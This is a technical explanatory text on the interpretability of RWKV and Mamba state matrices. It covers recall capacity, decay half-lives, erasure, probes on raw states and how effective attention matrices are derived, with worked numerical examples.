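With erasure, looking up the newer key returns exactly its own value. The older lookup becomes harder to interpret, because the older value shrinks to 6.4 while the interference from the newer one stays at 6. RWKV-7 has a separate removal key and per-channel erasure, so training can partly control this tradeoff.

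A linear map with 64 inputs can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 64 keys. The smallest model in the recall test of Peng and colleagues had a single 64 × 64 matrix in each of its two layers, yet it returned the right value for 73 percent of 256 keys. The model only has to rank the correct token above the other candidates, so it doesn't need exact values and can tolerate a good deal of interference.

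Peng and colleagues use this result to estimate how densely the state stores information. They count 24 bits for each pair recalled, 12 for the key and 12 for the value, since each comes from 4,096 possible tokens. The model recalls 72.93% of 256 pairs from a state of 8,192 numbers, which gives 0.547 bits per number. This count is generous, because the test only uses keys that were on the list, and a correct answer supplies just the 12 bits of the value. Counting only the value gives 0.27 bits per number. By either count, the model recovers less than one bit from each number, which takes 16 or 32 bits to store.

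Recall depends on more than state size. Peng and colleagues found that RWKV-6 did better than Mamba on the same kind of task, even though both have matrix states and input-dependent decay. A model can also fail to retrieve something that is still in its state. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains that Mamba computes its write, decay and read terms from the current token's representation alone. If the read vector from that token doesn't match the key under which the layer stored a fact, the model answers wrongly even though the fact is still in the state. You can't tell from the output whether this happened or whether the layer lost the fact or never stored it, but you can find out whether the fact is still there by testing the state directly.

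### Which token an entry came from

In an RWKV state matrix, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is a sum over all tokens so far, where each token contributes channel $a$ of its value times channel $b$ of its decayed key. Unlike in a transformer's cache, no entry belongs to a particular token.

The finished matrix doesn't determine which writes produced it either. For any keys and values,

$$v_1^{\top}k_1 + v_2^{\top}k_2 = v_1^{\top}(k_1-k_2) + (v_1+v_2)^{\top}k_2,$$

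so two different pairs of writes leave exactly the same state. Longer texts make the problem worse. Each write has 127 free numbers (64 for the key and 64 for the value, less one because scaling the key up and the value down changes nothing), so the 4,096 entries of a head could not pin down more than 32 writes even in principle.

Researchers therefore have to record keys, values and transitions while the model runs, then use the unrolled sum to split the state into one term per token. In that sum, the transitions multiply each write from the key side, so decay and erasure change the key that retrieves a token's value vector $v_i$ but leave $v_i$ itself unchanged. The transitions shrink the key in RWKV-6, and in RWKV-7 they also mix its channels.

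To test whether the write from token $m$ has survived, a researcher can save the token's key $k_m$ and value $v_m$, multiply a later state by $k_m$, and compare the result with $v_m$. A poor match can mean that the write has faded, that other writes interfere with it, or, in RWKV-7, that a different key now retrieves it. The researcher can tell which happened from the saved transitions.

In 2015, Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li found single cells in LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, that tracked features such as the position in a line or whether the text was inside quotation marks. Single entries of an RWKV matrix are less promising to examine, because the layer always reads an entry as part of a weighted sum over its row.

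### The size and rank of the matrices

Peng and colleagues inspected the states of the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 on ten books from the PG19 collection, each at least 8,192 tokens long. They measured the root mean square of the entries, a measure of their typical size. In RWKV-7, the entries stayed around 1 and did not grow with text length, while RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 constantly produced outliers in the thousands.

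A layer can produce numbers this large just by adding to its state without erasing. If it adds 1 to an entry at every token and multiplies the entry by a decay of 0.999, the entry approaches 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000. Large entries don't necessarily harm the model, because it normalises what it reads from each head. But a few outliers can dominate a distance or a probe computed on raw states.

Their other measure was the stable rank,

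$$\mathrm{SR}(S) = \left(\frac{\|S\|_F}{\|S\|_2}\right)^2 = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2},$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix, which give its strength along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A single write has a stable rank of 1, and a matrix that is equally strong in all 64 directions has a stable rank of 64. The ordinary rank counts every direction that is not exactly zero, so it says little once a text is longer than 64 tokens. The stable rank gives weak directions little weight.

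Beyond 32 tokens, RWKV-7 had a lower average stable rank than RWKV-5 and RWKV-6. Peng and colleagues found this puzzling because they treat a low stable rank as a rough sign that a matrix contains less information, yet RWKV-7 does best on memory tasks. They suggest that RWKV-7 stores important information more compactly.

The result may not need that explanation, because stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, although the matrix has three usable directions. A receptance orthogonal to the strongest direction can still read the other two without interference from it. If RWKV-7 writes one strong component for every text, the state's stable rank will be low no matter how much the weaker directions contain. Averaging over all heads could also hide a few that store much more than the rest. Stable rank describes the shape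 of the matrices well enough, but it is a poor estimate of how much a model can retrieve from them.

Another natural measurement is how much each token changes the state, $\|S_t - S_{t-1}\|$. It means different things in different versions of RWKV. Under the delta rule at full strength, with a key of length 1, the change is

$$S_t - S_{t-1} = \big(v_t^{\top} - S_{t-1}k_t^{\top}\big)\,k_t.$$

The bracket is the difference between the new value and the value the state already returns for this key. If the text repeats an association the state already holds, the change is zero, so a small change can mean that the token added nothing new, even if the token matters a great deal to the answer. RWKV-7 follows this pattern only roughly, because it also applies decay and uses separate keys for erasing and writing. RWKV-6 has no such correction and writes a repeated fact again at full strength. In both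 versions, the change also includes the decay of older content, so it helps to measure the write and the loss separately.

### Probes on the raw state

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested whether Mamba's final state can serve as a summary of a sentence. They ran sentences through the 130-million-parameter Mamba without further training and trained a small classifier on the state. One task was CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier gave the same label to all 1,043 validation sentences, including the 322 unacceptable ones. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.000 in all three runs. A classifier trained on the model's outputs, averaged over all tokens, reached 0.253.

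Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the state vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the average cosine similarity between states was 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. The printed values for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. They conclude that the classifier received a practically constant input.

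However, other results in the same paper show that the tiny differences between final states carry some information about meaning. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a classifier trained on the final state reached 79.0 percent accuracy, against 84.4 percent for the averaged outputs (one run each). On a test of sentence similarity, the cosine between final states had a rank correlation of 0.281 with human ratings, slightly better than the 0.236 for the cosine between averaged outputs, though both are poor.

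We would expect a similarity of 0.9999 if every state were the sum of a large shared vector and a difference about one percent as long. The classifier began with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector separately and leaves the shared part in place. Subtracting the average state over many texts would remove the shared part. Wagh and Singh also averaged over the 16 state entries in each channel before training the classifier, although Mamba itself reads those entries with separate weights. Their experiment shows that this summary of the state is a bad input for a classifier, but it is weak evidence about what the full state contains.

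The same precautions apply to RWKV, whose larger matrices also make overfitting easier. With 3.1 million input numbers and a few thousand labelled sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Probing one head at a time reduces the input to 4,096 numbers, and training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how much of its score comes from overfitting.

### What survives when a program saves the state

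Researchers can test what the state preserves, without using a probe, by saving it after one text and continuing from it later. Hou and Yang did this for document search. Their system reads each document in advance and stores the final state. When a query arrives, the model continues from that state, reading only the query's tokens, and a separate network uses the updated state to score the document's relevance.

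The model processes the document before it sees any query, so the saved state has to contain enough information to judge the document's relevance to later queries. Hou and Yang report that states from ordinary RWKV language models lose significant information when used this way. They first fine-tuned the models to match queries with relevant documents, then froze them while training the scoring network. Their success therefore shows what RWKV states can hold after suitable training, but it is weaker evidence about the states of a model trained only to predict the next token.

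They also found that states from a quarter of the layers, spaced evenly through the network, kept 98.62 percent of the full performance. The layers' states therefore hold much of the same information about relevance. But relevance is a coarse property, and the result doesn't show that a quarter of the layers would be enough to recall a specific detail, such as a phone number, from the document.

In *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao (2026) ran a pretrained RWKV-7 with about 0.1 billion parameters on prompts asking it to play different roles, such as a Linux terminal, a poet or a dietitian. He plotted the final states in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. The states for technical roles formed a separate group from those for creative roles. This is compatible with the near-identical directions that Wagh and Singh found in Mamba, because t-SNE normally works from the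 distances between points, and a vector that all the states share cancels out of those distances.

The plot can't show whether the state represents a role or only the vocabulary of the prompt, since prompts about programming and poetry use different words. A test on roles described in similar words would help separate the two. Xiao also trained a generative model to produce the states of a single layer from a text description. As evidence that the generated states are meaningful, he compares sample stories but reports no score.

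All of these experiments need care at the start of a text, because Peng and colleagues found that RWKV-7 can fail to recall a passage's first word. They tested it on 142 questions from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, in which the answer is the passage's first word and appears nowhere else in it. The 0.1-billion-parameter model answered 9.2 percent correctly, and 36.6 percent when the researchers put the marker that separates documents in front of the passage. The same change raised the 0.4-billion-parameter model from 28.9 to 48.6 percent.

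Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble keeping the first token in memory. Decay over distance can't explain why adding a marker at the front helps, because the first word is still just as far from the end of the passage. The marker more likely helps by changing how the layer writes that word. Without it, token shift blends the word with a vector of zeros, so its key and value differ from those the same word would produce anywhere else. Peng and colleagues did not compare the writes directly, but researchers studying what a state retains should start each text with the marker and check that their results don't depend on it.

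## What decay parameters show about memory length

Decay is the easiest part of a linear RNN's memory to read. In RWKV-4 and RWKV-5, each channel's decay factor is a trained constant that researchers can compute from the weights without running the model. The factor gives the rate at which a channel fades, but how long the model retains information also depends on what the layer writes, what other layers do and, in RWKV-7, erasure.

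### From a decay factor to a half-life

If a layer multiplies a stored number by $w$ at every token, then $w^n$ of it remains after $n$ tokens. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half remains:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln w}.$$

A decay factor of 0.9 gives a half-life of about 7 tokens, 0.99 about 69 and 0.999 about 693. For a factor $w$ near 1, the half-life is roughly $0.69/(1-w)$. On a plot of the factors from 0 to 1, the points for 0.99 and 0.999 almost coincide, although one channel holds its content about ten times as long as the other. Plotting half-lives on a logarithmic scale separates them.

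Rounding can also distort half-life estimates. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds any decay factor above 0.998 to exactly 1, which turns a half-life of 400 tokens into an infinite one. In *Eagle and Finch*, Peng and colleagues used bfloat16 for most parameters but computed the recurrence in 32 bits. Anyone who computes half-lives from a checkpoint should also use 32 bits.

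### How each version sets its decay

| Version | Decay factor at each token | Range | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | $\exp(-w)$, with $w \ge 0$ | 0 to 1 | No |
| RWKV-5 | $\exp(-\exp(\omega))$ | 0 to 1 | No |
| RWKV-6 | $\exp(-\exp(d_t))$ | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| RWKV-7 | $\exp(-e^{-0.5}\,\sigma(x_t))$ | 0.545 to 1 | Yes |

The RWKV-4 paper requires the decay rate $w$ to be non-negative but lists starting values for it from −5 to 3. A negative rate would make old content grow, so the listed values only make sense as logarithms of the rate. Read this way, RWKV-4 uses the same double exponential that *Eagle and Finch* gives for RWKV-5.

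The double exponential keeps the decay factor between 0 and 1 whatever value training gives $\omega$, but it is easy to misread. If a checkpoint stores −6 for a channel, applying only one exponential gives 0.0025, which would mean the channel forgets almost everything at each step. The correct factor is $\exp(-e^{-6})$, or 0.9975, which gives a half-life of 280 tokens.

In RWKV-6, the low-rank network that computes the text-dependent offset in $d_t$ produces numbers between −1 and 1 (64 of them in the 1.6- and 3.1-billion-parameter models), then multiplies them by a trained matrix. The size of a channel's offset therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights in its column of that matrix. This gives a shortest and a longest possible half-life for each channel from the weights alone, though the model may never come near either limit on real text.

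RWKV-7 replaces the inner exponential with a sigmoid. The candle-mi code computes the logarithm of the decay factor as −0.6065 times the sigmoid of a low-rank network's output $x_t$. The half-life from decay alone is therefore at least 1.14 tokens, with no upper limit.

### Trained values and starting values

In the RWKV-4 paper, Peng and colleagues plot the decay factors of every layer of the 169-million-parameter model, sorted by size within each layer. Many factors in the first layer are close to 0, and several in the last layers are equal or very close to 1. They suggest that the first layer does local work, such as parsing, while the last layers preserve information across the whole text.

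In RWKV-4, a channel with a decay factor of 0 still draws on the current token and the two before it. The layer reads its state before applying the next decay, so the channel averages the current token's value with the previous token's. Token shift has already blended each of those values with the token before it.

Peng and colleagues say that the pattern comes partly from training and partly from the starting values, which already differ by layer. The two papers give the starting formulas, and the half-lives below follow from them, in tokens:

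| Channel | RWKV-4, first layer | RWKV-4, last layer | RWKV-5, first layer | RWKV-5, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 103 | 103 | 280 | 280 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 14 | 13 | 80 |
| Fastest | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

An untrained RWKV-4 would therefore also show fast channels in the first layer and slower ones in the last. Its slowest channels start with a decay factor of 0.993, which already looks close to 1 on such a plot. The published plot does not subtract the starting values, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

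RWKV-6 starts from nearly the same decays as RWKV-5, because the weights of its low-rank network begin within 0.0001 of zero. *Eagle and Finch* also trains the decay parameters at twice the normal learning rate, so they can move away from their starting values faster than other weights.

In RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, the starting half-lives also differ between heads, because the formula runs across all the channels of a layer and each head takes a consecutive block of them. With 2,048 channels and 32 heads, the first head of the first layer starts with half-lives of 181 to 280 tokens, and the last head with about 2. Pooling a layer's channels hides this difference.

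A very long half-life is weak evidence of very long memory. Peng and colleagues trained RWKV-4 on stretches of 1,024 tokens. Over that distance, a channel with a decay factor of 0.9999 (a half-life of 6,931 tokens) keeps 90 percent of its content, and a channel with a factor of 1 (an infinite half-life) keeps all of it, so training did little to favor one over the other.

The RWKV-4 plot doesn't apply to RWKV-6 or RWKV-7, where each channel's decay factor changes at every token. To get a distribution for those models, one has to run them on a chosen text, and the distribution will change with the text.

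### Logging a decay that depends on the text

Candle-mi's decay hook returns one value per channel for every token, so a full log takes only as much space as the residual stream.

The share of token $i$'s write that decay leaves in a channel when token $t$ reads it is the product of the factors in between. Adding logarithms is more convenient:

$$R_{i\to t} = \exp\Big(\sum_{j=i+1}^{t-1} \ln w_j\Big).$$

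This sum is for RWKV-6. In RWKV-7 it runs to $t$, because the layer updates its state before reading it. For RWKV-6, Candle-mi keeps a running total of the logarithms, so finding the sum between any two tokens takes a single subtraction. The method fails if a factor rounds to 0, because 0 has no finite logarithm.

The candle-mi documentation describes the hook's output as decay weights for both versions, but the code returns the decay factor for RWKV-6 and its logarithm for RWKV-7. A recorded value of −0.001 from RWKV-7 therefore means a decay factor of 0.999. Negative values indicate that the recorded values are logarithms.

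Averages of the decay factor over tokens are misleading. Suppose an RWKV-6 channel has a factor of 0.999 at 49 tokens and 0.1 at the full stop that follows. The average factor is 0.981, which would leave 38 percent of the content after 50 tokens, but the actual product is 0.095. Averaging the logarithms gives the right total, equivalent to a constant factor of 0.954 and a half-life of about 15 tokens. That half-life is also misleading, because the content stays above 95 percent for 49 tokens and then falls to a tenth of its size in one step. A plot of $R_{i\to t}$ against $t$ shows the drop and the token that caused it.

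### What a half-life leaves out

A channel can have a half-life of thousands of tokens and still hold nothing useful. The layer writes little to the channel if the keys there are always near zero, and reads little from it if the receptance is. Neither condition can be inferred from the decay, so a slow decay shows only that a channel could hold long-term memory.

In RWKV-4, a fast channel can retain a token's value for many half-lives if the token has a large key. The model divides one running total by another, and decay shrinks both equally. Suppose that a channel has a decay factor of 0.5 and that one token writes the value 10 with a weight of 1. If the next ten tokens have keys that give them a millionth of that weight, the channel's average is still within half a percent of 10, even though the stored numbers are about a thousand times smaller. Newer tokens displace the old value only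 when they outweigh it. The half-life is therefore the time in which a write loses half its weight relative to a new one.

Later versions normalise each head's output, which cancels any shrinking that affects the whole head equally. Decay therefore changes the normalised output only when some columns fade faster than others or when the layer writes something new.

One layer's half-life also doesn't determine how long the model holds a fact, because a higher layer can copy the fact into its own state. Suppose that layer 3 has a half-life of one token and layer 15 has a half-life of 693 tokens. Layer 3 stores a fact at token 10 and reads it into the residual stream at token 11. If layer 15 writes the fact to its own state at token 11, 61 percent of that write remains at token 500.

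An experiment in the RWKV-4 paper is consistent with this kind of relay. Peng and colleagues applied activation patching to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower whose answer is "Paris", corrupting the tower's name with noise. In the 24-layer, 430-million-parameter model, the fact appeared in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel", and passed to later tokens mostly in layer 20. They describe only one prompt, so the result shows that such a relay can happen but not how often it does.

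### Erasure in two dimensions

In RWKV-7, a stored value can disappear at once from a channel with a decay near 1. The layer multiplies the old state by the transition $G_t = \mathrm{diag}(w_t) - \hat\kappa_t^{\top}(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)$, where $\hat\kappa_t$ is the removal key and $a_t$ is the erasure strength. For example, suppose a state with one value channel and two key channels is $S = (10,\ 4)$, both decay factors are 0.999 (a half-life of 693 tokens), and both entries of $a_t$ are 1. Decay alone would leave $(9.99,\ 3.996)$, but with the removal key $\hat\kappa_t = (1,\ 0)$, the transition leaves $(-0.01,\ 3.996)$, which removes almost all of the first value in one step.

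Suppose first that the removal key is (1, 0). Then

$$S\,G_t = (10,\ 4)\begin{pmatrix}-0.001 & 0\\ 0 & 0.999\end{pmatrix} = (-0.01,\ 3.996).$$

One token has cleared the first channel and left the second to fade normally.

If the removal key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the erasure mixes the channels:

$$S\,G_t = (10,\ 4)\begin{pmatrix}0.639 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.359\end{pmatrix} = (4.47,\ -3.364).$$

The first number has more than halved and the second has changed sign, and no decay factor between 0 and 1 could change a sign. Looking up the removal key (0.6, 0.8) returned 9.2 before the update and −0.009 after it. Looking up the perpendicular key (0.8, −0.6) returned 5.6 before and 5.594 after, a loss of 0.1 percent, as decay predicts. As with the delta rule, the update removed only the content under the removal key. That key has components in both channels, so neither channel's decay describes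 the loss.

When both channels have the same decay $w$ and the same erasure strength $a$, the update multiplies the content stored along the removal key by $w - a$. This factor can be negative, which leaves the half-life formula undefined. Negative factors may be useful to the model. Xiao cites a 2024 result by Grazzi and colleagues that linear RNNs whose transitions can only multiply by factors between 0 and 1 fail at tasks such as parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even), and that allowing factors down to −1 removes this limitation.

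Erasure can also shorten memory gradually. A write survives an update best when its key is at right angles to the removal key. If removal keys pointed in random directions in a head with 64 key channels, each full-strength update would remove 1/64 of a stored write on average, giving a half-life of 44 tokens even without decay. At a tenth of the strength, the half-life would be about 440 tokens. Trained removal keys are not random, so these figures only show how large the effect could be. Measuring it requires the removal keys and erasure strengths at each token. candle-mi has no hook for either, but its effective attention matrix combines decay and erasure.

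### Changing the decay and measuring the effect

One direct way to test what decay does is to change it in a trained model and see whether the output changes. Bosco and Srinivasan came close to this when they held the step size constant in Falcon-Mamba, which had no effect on refusals, but doing so fixed the scale of the write as well as the decay. The result gives little evidence about recall over long distances, which a refusal may not require.

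Peng and colleagues compare separately trained RWKV models. A 170-million-parameter RWKV-6 scored 44.5 percent on LAMBADA, against 33.1 percent for an RWKV-4 trained on the same text. The two versions differ in their states, gates and token shift as well as their decay, so the gain can't be attributed to decay.

In another comparison from the same paper, Peng and colleagues trained six-layer RWKV-6 models on 1.6 billion tokens with the input-dependent part of token shift removed, either everywhere or everywhere except in the decay calculation.

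| Input-dependent token shift | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.910 |
| Only for decay | 2.923 |
| Nowhere | 2.926 |

Restoring the token shift's dependence on the input for decay improved the loss by 0.003. That difference is small enough to come from chance in training, and the paper gives only one figure per variant, so chance can't be ruled out. Decay still depended on the input in all three models, because RWKV-6 applies a second low-rank network after the token shift. The models were also trained on stretches of 512 tokens, which left little room for long memory to help.

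Neither comparison alters the decay of a trained RWKV model. Candle-mi's hooks can't alter it either, because its RWKV decay hook is read-only and its state interventions change the write. But the double exponential makes decay easy to change by editing the weights. Adding $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to a channel's $\omega$ in RWKV-5, or to the trained vector inside $d_t$ in RWKV-6, doubles the rate of decay and halves the channel's half-life at every token. Subtracting $\ln 2$ doubles the half-life. In RWKV-7, adding $\ln 2$ to the bias of the decay network has nearly the same effect on slow channels, but the sigmoid limits the change in fast ones.

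Such an edit needs controls. Making a channel slower preserves everything in its column, including interference from other writes, so a worse answer would not show that the channel was unimportant. Each head normalises its output, so a larger column also reduces the other columns' share of it. In RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, editing one layer also changes the decays that the layers above it compute. Forcing the edited model to use the higher layers' decays from an unedited run would at least prevent those changes. Applying the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen channels would show whether the slow ones matter more than the rest.

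## Deriving an effective attention matrix from the recurrence

Decay and erasure determine how much of a token's write survives until a later token reads the state. The write's contribution to the output also depends on the key under which the layer stored it and on what the later token looks up. An effective attention matrix combines all of this into one number for each pair of tokens. Researchers derive it by unrolling the recurrence until the layer's output at token $t$ is a weighted sum of the values so far:

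$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i.$$

The weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ goes in row $t$ and column $i$ of the matrix.

The weights also have to depend on the input. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) uses this to test whether a layer performs attention. Most state space models before Mamba fail this test because unrolling them gives the same matrix for every input.

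### The earlier result for Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, had already unrolled Mamba's recurrence. Take a single channel with input $x_t$ and output $y_t$. Its state $h_t$ is a list of N numbers, and the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $A_t$ holds the decay factors, $B_t$ writes the input to the state and $C_t$ reads from it. Starting from an empty state, the third output is

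$$y_3 = C_3A_3A_2B_1x_1 + C_3A_3B_2x_2 + C_3B_3x_3.$$

The same pattern holds at every token, so the weight of token $i$ at token $t$ is

$$\alpha_{t,i} = C_t\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}A_j\Big)B_i.$$

Here $C_t$ acts like a query and $B_i$ like a key, while the product gives the fraction that remains of what token $i$ wrote.

Each channel has its own matrix, which is the sum of N matrices, one for each number in the channel's state. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a transformer with 3 attention heads, and estimate that a Mamba layer produces about 100N times as many matrices. However, all channels in a layer share the same $B$ and $C$ before the step size scales the write, so their matrices differ only through the decay and the step size.

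This derivation covers only the state space part of a Mamba layer. Zimerman and colleagues include the surrounding components by writing each one as a matrix and multiplying them all together. The gate multiplies the output at token $t$ by a number, which scales row $t$. The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, which scales a column. A short convolution, which blends each token with a few before it, becomes a matrix with the filter's weights along its diagonals. For Mamba-2, they add a factor that divides each head's output by its standard deviation. The gate, the sigmoid and the standard deviation all depend on the text, so they treat the values from the actual run as constants.

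### RWKV-4: a weighted average in each channel

RWKV-4 keeps two running totals and divides one by the other. Zimerman and colleagues start from the written-out form of that division. After two tokens, the first total is

$$a_2 = e^{-w}\odot e^{k_1}\odot v_1 + e^{k_2}\odot v_2,$$

so by the time token $t$ reads the state, the layer has applied the decay to token $i$'s write $t-1-i$ times. Write $q_{t,i}$ for the weight that token $i$ still has when token $t$ reads:

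$$q_{t,i} = e^{k_i}\,e^{-(t-1-i)w}\ \ (i<t), \qquad q_{t,t} = e^{k_t}\,e^{u}.$$

The division turns each of these into a share of their total:

$$wkv_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\odot v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{q_{t,i}}{\sum_{m=1}^{t}q_{t,m}}.$$

The general formula that Zimerman and colleagues print next appears to mix up its indices, giving every earlier token the key of the current one. Taken literally, it would make the keys cancel, and the matrix would be the same for every text. The weights above follow directly from the written-out division and avoid this problem.

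Suppose one channel has a decay factor of 0.5, three tokens have key weights $e^{k}$ of 4, 1 and 1, and the current token's bonus factor $e^{u}$ is 1. At token 3, the first token's weight has halved to 2 and the other two have weight 1 each, so token 3's row of the effective attention matrix is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the values are 10, 2 and 6, the weighted average is 7. The recurrence's running totals give the same result, $(6+22)/(1+3)=7$.

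The weights in each row are never negative and add up to 1, as in a transformer, but RWKV-4 has a separate matrix for every channel. The matrices are also more constrained than a transformer's. Dividing the weight of one earlier token by that of another gives

$$\frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\alpha_{t,m}} = e^{(i-m)w + k_i - k_m},$$

which doesn't depend on $t$. If token 1 outweighs token 2 by two to one in some channel at token 3, it still does at token 300.

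To include the gate, Zimerman and colleagues multiply row $t$ by $\sigma(r_t)$, after which the row no longer adds up to 1.

### RWKV-6: one matrix per head

From RWKV-5 onwards, the receptance selects what to read, so it becomes part of the weights. Jacopin derives the matrix for RWKV-6 in an appendix to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026), a study that compares how six transformers and one RWKV-6 model process software tests. The derivation unrolls the state and reads it with the receptance, $o_t^{\top} = S_t\,r_t^{\top}$. For three tokens this gives

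$$o_3 = (r_3\cdot k_3)\,v_3 + D_{3,2}\,(r_3\cdot k_2)\,v_2 + D_{3,1}\,(r_3\cdot k_1)\,v_1,$$

where $D_{t,i}$ is the product of the decay factors $w_j$ from token $i+1$ to token $t$. The raw weight is therefore

$$\tilde\alpha_{t,i} = D_{t,i}\,(r_t\cdot k_i).$$

Every value channel in a head shares this weight, so there is one matrix per head.

The code in candle-mi computes the weights differently:

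$$\tilde\alpha_{t,i} = \sum_{c} r_{t,c}\,k_{i,c}\prod_{j=i+1}^{t-1} w_{j,c}\ \ (i<t), \qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,t} = \sum_c r_{t,c}\,k_{t,c}\,u_c,$$

where $c$ runs over the key channels of the head and $u$ is the trained bonus for the current token. It differs from the appendix in three ways:

- The code multiplies the decays separately in each channel and puts them inside the sum. Jacopin's formula places the decay outside the dot product, which works only if every channel decays at the same rate. His description of his own program does say that it computes the decay channel by channel.
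- The code stops the product at token $t-1$, because RWKV-6 reads the state before applying the current token's decay.
- The code multiplies the current token's weight by the bonus $u$, which the appendix leaves out.

The code agrees with the explicit sum that *Eagle and Finch* (Peng et al.) gives for RWKV-6, so it matches the model's computation. The same formula covers RWKV-5 if $w$ is constant.

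In a small example, a head has two key channels, and we read its state at token 4. The decay is (0.9, 0.5) at every token, the receptance is (1, 1) and the bonus is (0.5, 0.5).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Factor on the key in the code's form | (0.81, 0.25) | (0.9, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Raw weight, code's form | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
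| Raw weight, appendix's form | 0.73 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 1.00 |

The last row uses channel-by-channel decay, as Jacopin describes. In the code's form, token 1's first key channel has decayed twice, to $0.9^2=0.81$, and its second key channel is zero. The appendix's form gives the current token twice as much weight as the code's form does, and token 2 half as much.

Jacopin ran his experiments in a separate program, plip-rs, so candle-mi's code doesn't show which form produced his numbers. He reports that plip-rs agrees with a Python reference version on synthetic inputs, up to rounding. If both programs implement the same formula, their agreement can't show whether that formula matches the model. A better check is to multiply the raw weights by the values, add up the products, and compare the sum with the head's output just before normalisation, which it should match to within rounding error.

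### RWKV-7: carrying the receptance backwards

In RWKV-7, the transition $G_j = \mathrm{diag}(w_j) - \hat\kappa_j^{\top}(a_j\odot\hat\kappa_j)$ is a full matrix, because the erasure term mixes the key channels. Multiplying the unrolled state, which Xiao also writes out for RWKV-7, by the receptance gives

$$S_t\,r_t^{\top} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i^{\top}\,\big(\tilde k_i\,G_{i+1}G_{i+2}\cdots G_t\,r_t^{\top}\big).$$

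The bracket is a row vector times a chain of square matrices times a column vector, so it is a single number, the raw weight $\tilde\alpha_{t,i}$. The product includes $G_t$ because RWKV-7 updates the state before reading it.

The order of the matrices matters, so a program can't get the product for any pair of tokens from a running total of logarithms, as it can for RWKV-6. Candle-mi works from the right instead. It starts with a vector $\ell$ equal to the receptance $r_t$ and takes its dot product with $\tilde k_t$, which gives the weight of the current token. Then it moves back one token at a time, for $j = t, t-1, \ldots, 2$:

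$$\ell \leftarrow w_j\odot\ell - \big((a_j\odot\hat\kappa_j)\cdot\ell\big)\,\hat\kappa_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{t,j-1} = \ell\cdot\tilde k_{j-1}.$$

Each step multiplies $\ell$ by $G_j$ without building the matrix. With 64 key channels, this takes a few hundred multiplications instead of the 4,096 needed for a full 64 × 64 matrix.

Take two tokens with no decay and full erasure. The layer stores the first under the key (1, 0) and the second under (0.6, 0.8), which also serves as the removal key. If the receptance at token 2 is (1, 0), the second token's weight is 0.6. The backward step turns $\ell$ into

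$$(1,\ 0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.64,\ -0.48),$$

so the first token's weight is 0.64. Without erasure it would be 1.

If the receptance is (0, 1) instead, the second token's weight is 0.8 and $\ell$ becomes (−0.48, 0.36), so the first token's weight is −0.48. The first token's key is orthogonal to this receptance, so without erasure the token would contribute nothing. Because the second token's key has nonzero entries in both channels, erasing along it moves part of the old content into the other channel with a minus sign. Erasure alone can therefore produce negative weights in RWKV-7, even when no key or receptance has a negative entry.

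### Negative weights and rescaling

Transformer attention weights are never negative, and each row sums to 1. The raw weights in RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 have neither property. To compare RWKV-6 with transformers, Jacopin replaces negative weights with 0 (a ReLU) and divides each row by its sum (L1 normalisation). Candle-mi does the same for both RWKV-6 and RWKV-7. To display each matrix, Zimerman and colleagues take absolute values and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The table applies these choices to the RWKV-6 example, along with a version that keeps the signs.

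| Treatment | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop negatives, divide by the sum | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute values, keep signs | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Absolute values, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The last row assumes that 0.81 is the largest absolute weight in the matrix. The ReLU removes token 3, although its raw weight is as large in absolute value as token 2's. A softmax would not solve this problem, because it would give a positive share to a token with a raw weight of 0, which contributes nothing.

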